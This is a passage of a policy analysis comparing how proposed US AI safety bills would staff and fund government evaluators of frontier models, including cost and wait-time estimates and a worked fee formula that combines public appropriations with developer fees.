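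Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The bill is a discussion draft that followed an outline its sponsors published on 19 November. Representative Don Beyer said then that they were still asking experts to comment on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

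Evaluators placed inside companies could learn a developer's systems in advance and start work on an unfinished model, which would save much of the setup time. But this would take more people, because a team at Google couldn't help with a queue at Meta. Suppose ten developers each launch five models a year and each model needs 12 team-weeks. With two teams at each company, 20 in all, the average wait would be six weeks. A shared pool of 14 teams would keep it under two weeks. Matching that with separate teams would take three at each company, or 30 in all, and the government would spend $39 million a year on staff instead of $18 million for the shared pool.

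Half of the ten open-weight developers are in China and would be very unlikely to let US officials work in their offices. Evaluators would have to test those models from Washington or San Francisco, if the developers submitted them at all. A budget that covers only embedded teams would not fund that work.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is useful, since a new evaluator has to hire people, buy computing and write tests. But it only helps if the money arrives when the bill becomes law, because a regulator that received its first funding when evaluations began would have no staff to do them.

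The table compares the five proposals. Where a cell says "probably", the answer follows from who does the testing.

| Proposal | Who examines models or safeguards | Who pays them | What the government has to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and IVOs | Taxpayers and fees for CAISI; developers for IVOs | 27 duties, with up to $100 million a year and optional fees |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and IVOs | Developers | Rules, licences and the review of reports, with no new money |
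| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Probably developers | Rules, licences and decisions to block models |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Probably developers | The same, plus approval of each covered release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Probably taxpayers | Teams at each company, and separate teams for foreign models |

The June draft comes closest to matching its funding to the duties it would impose. The SAFE AI Act would require the most government testing, so it depends most on a large and reliable budget.

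### A public base with fees on top

A law could use public money for a fixed amount of work each year and charge large developers for anything above it. Taxpayers would fund the staff who develop the tests and a core of permanent teams, because the evaluator needs both however many models are submitted. Fee revenue would rise and fall with the number of submissions, which a yearly budget can't do.

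Suppose again that an evaluator needs $50 million to test 60 releases. Of this, $10 million is for fixed costs and the rest comes to $667,000 per release. Congress provides $30 million, and eight small developers with one release each pay nothing. The charge for everyone else is

fee per release = (total cost − public base) ÷ number of paying releases

| Releases submitted | Total cost | Fees needed | Paying releases | Fee per release |
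|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $36.7 million | $6.7 million | 32 | $208,000 |
| 60 | $50 million | $20 million | 52 | $385,000 |
| 75 | $60 million | $30 million | 67 | $448,000 |

With 60 releases, the fee is 40% of the $962,000 that the same developers would pay if fees covered all costs. If submissions rose to 75, the evaluator would get the extra $10 million automatically. With a fixed public budget of $50 million, the evaluator would have to leave 15 models untested or spend less on each one.

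The evaluator couldn't hire and dismiss people as quickly as the table implies. It would need a reserve, or contractors for busy periods. Fees it could spend without further permission would also help in a shutdown. If companies paid $20 million at the start of the year, that money alone would cover about 21 weeks at full cost.

The main danger is that Congress gradually shifts more of the cost to companies. If it cut the base from $30 million to $20 million, the fee with 60 releases would rise by half, to $577,000. A rule like PDUFA's, which stops the agency from using its fees if public funding falls too low, discourages such cuts but can shut down the whole programme. A gentler rule would cap total fees at the public base, so companies would never supply more than half of the budget, compared with 78% for drug review. Fees would reach that cap at 75 releases, and any further growth would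 need more money from Congress.

Under mixed funding, companies would still lobby over the fee, and an administration could still dismiss the director. But the evaluator could survive for a while if it lost one source of money, so threats to withhold funding would be less effective.

The June draft already combines appropriations with developer fees, so Congress could adapt it. Congress would need to limit fees to costs that the appropriation doesn't cover, write the formula into the law and guarantee a minimum of public money. It would also have to decide whether to charge the companies whose releases need evaluation. The draft would charge only developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations, and probably no more than five open-weight releases a year pass that threshold. If a mandate covered 50 open-weight releases a year, companies that mostly sell closed models would pay nearly all the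 fees for evaluating them.
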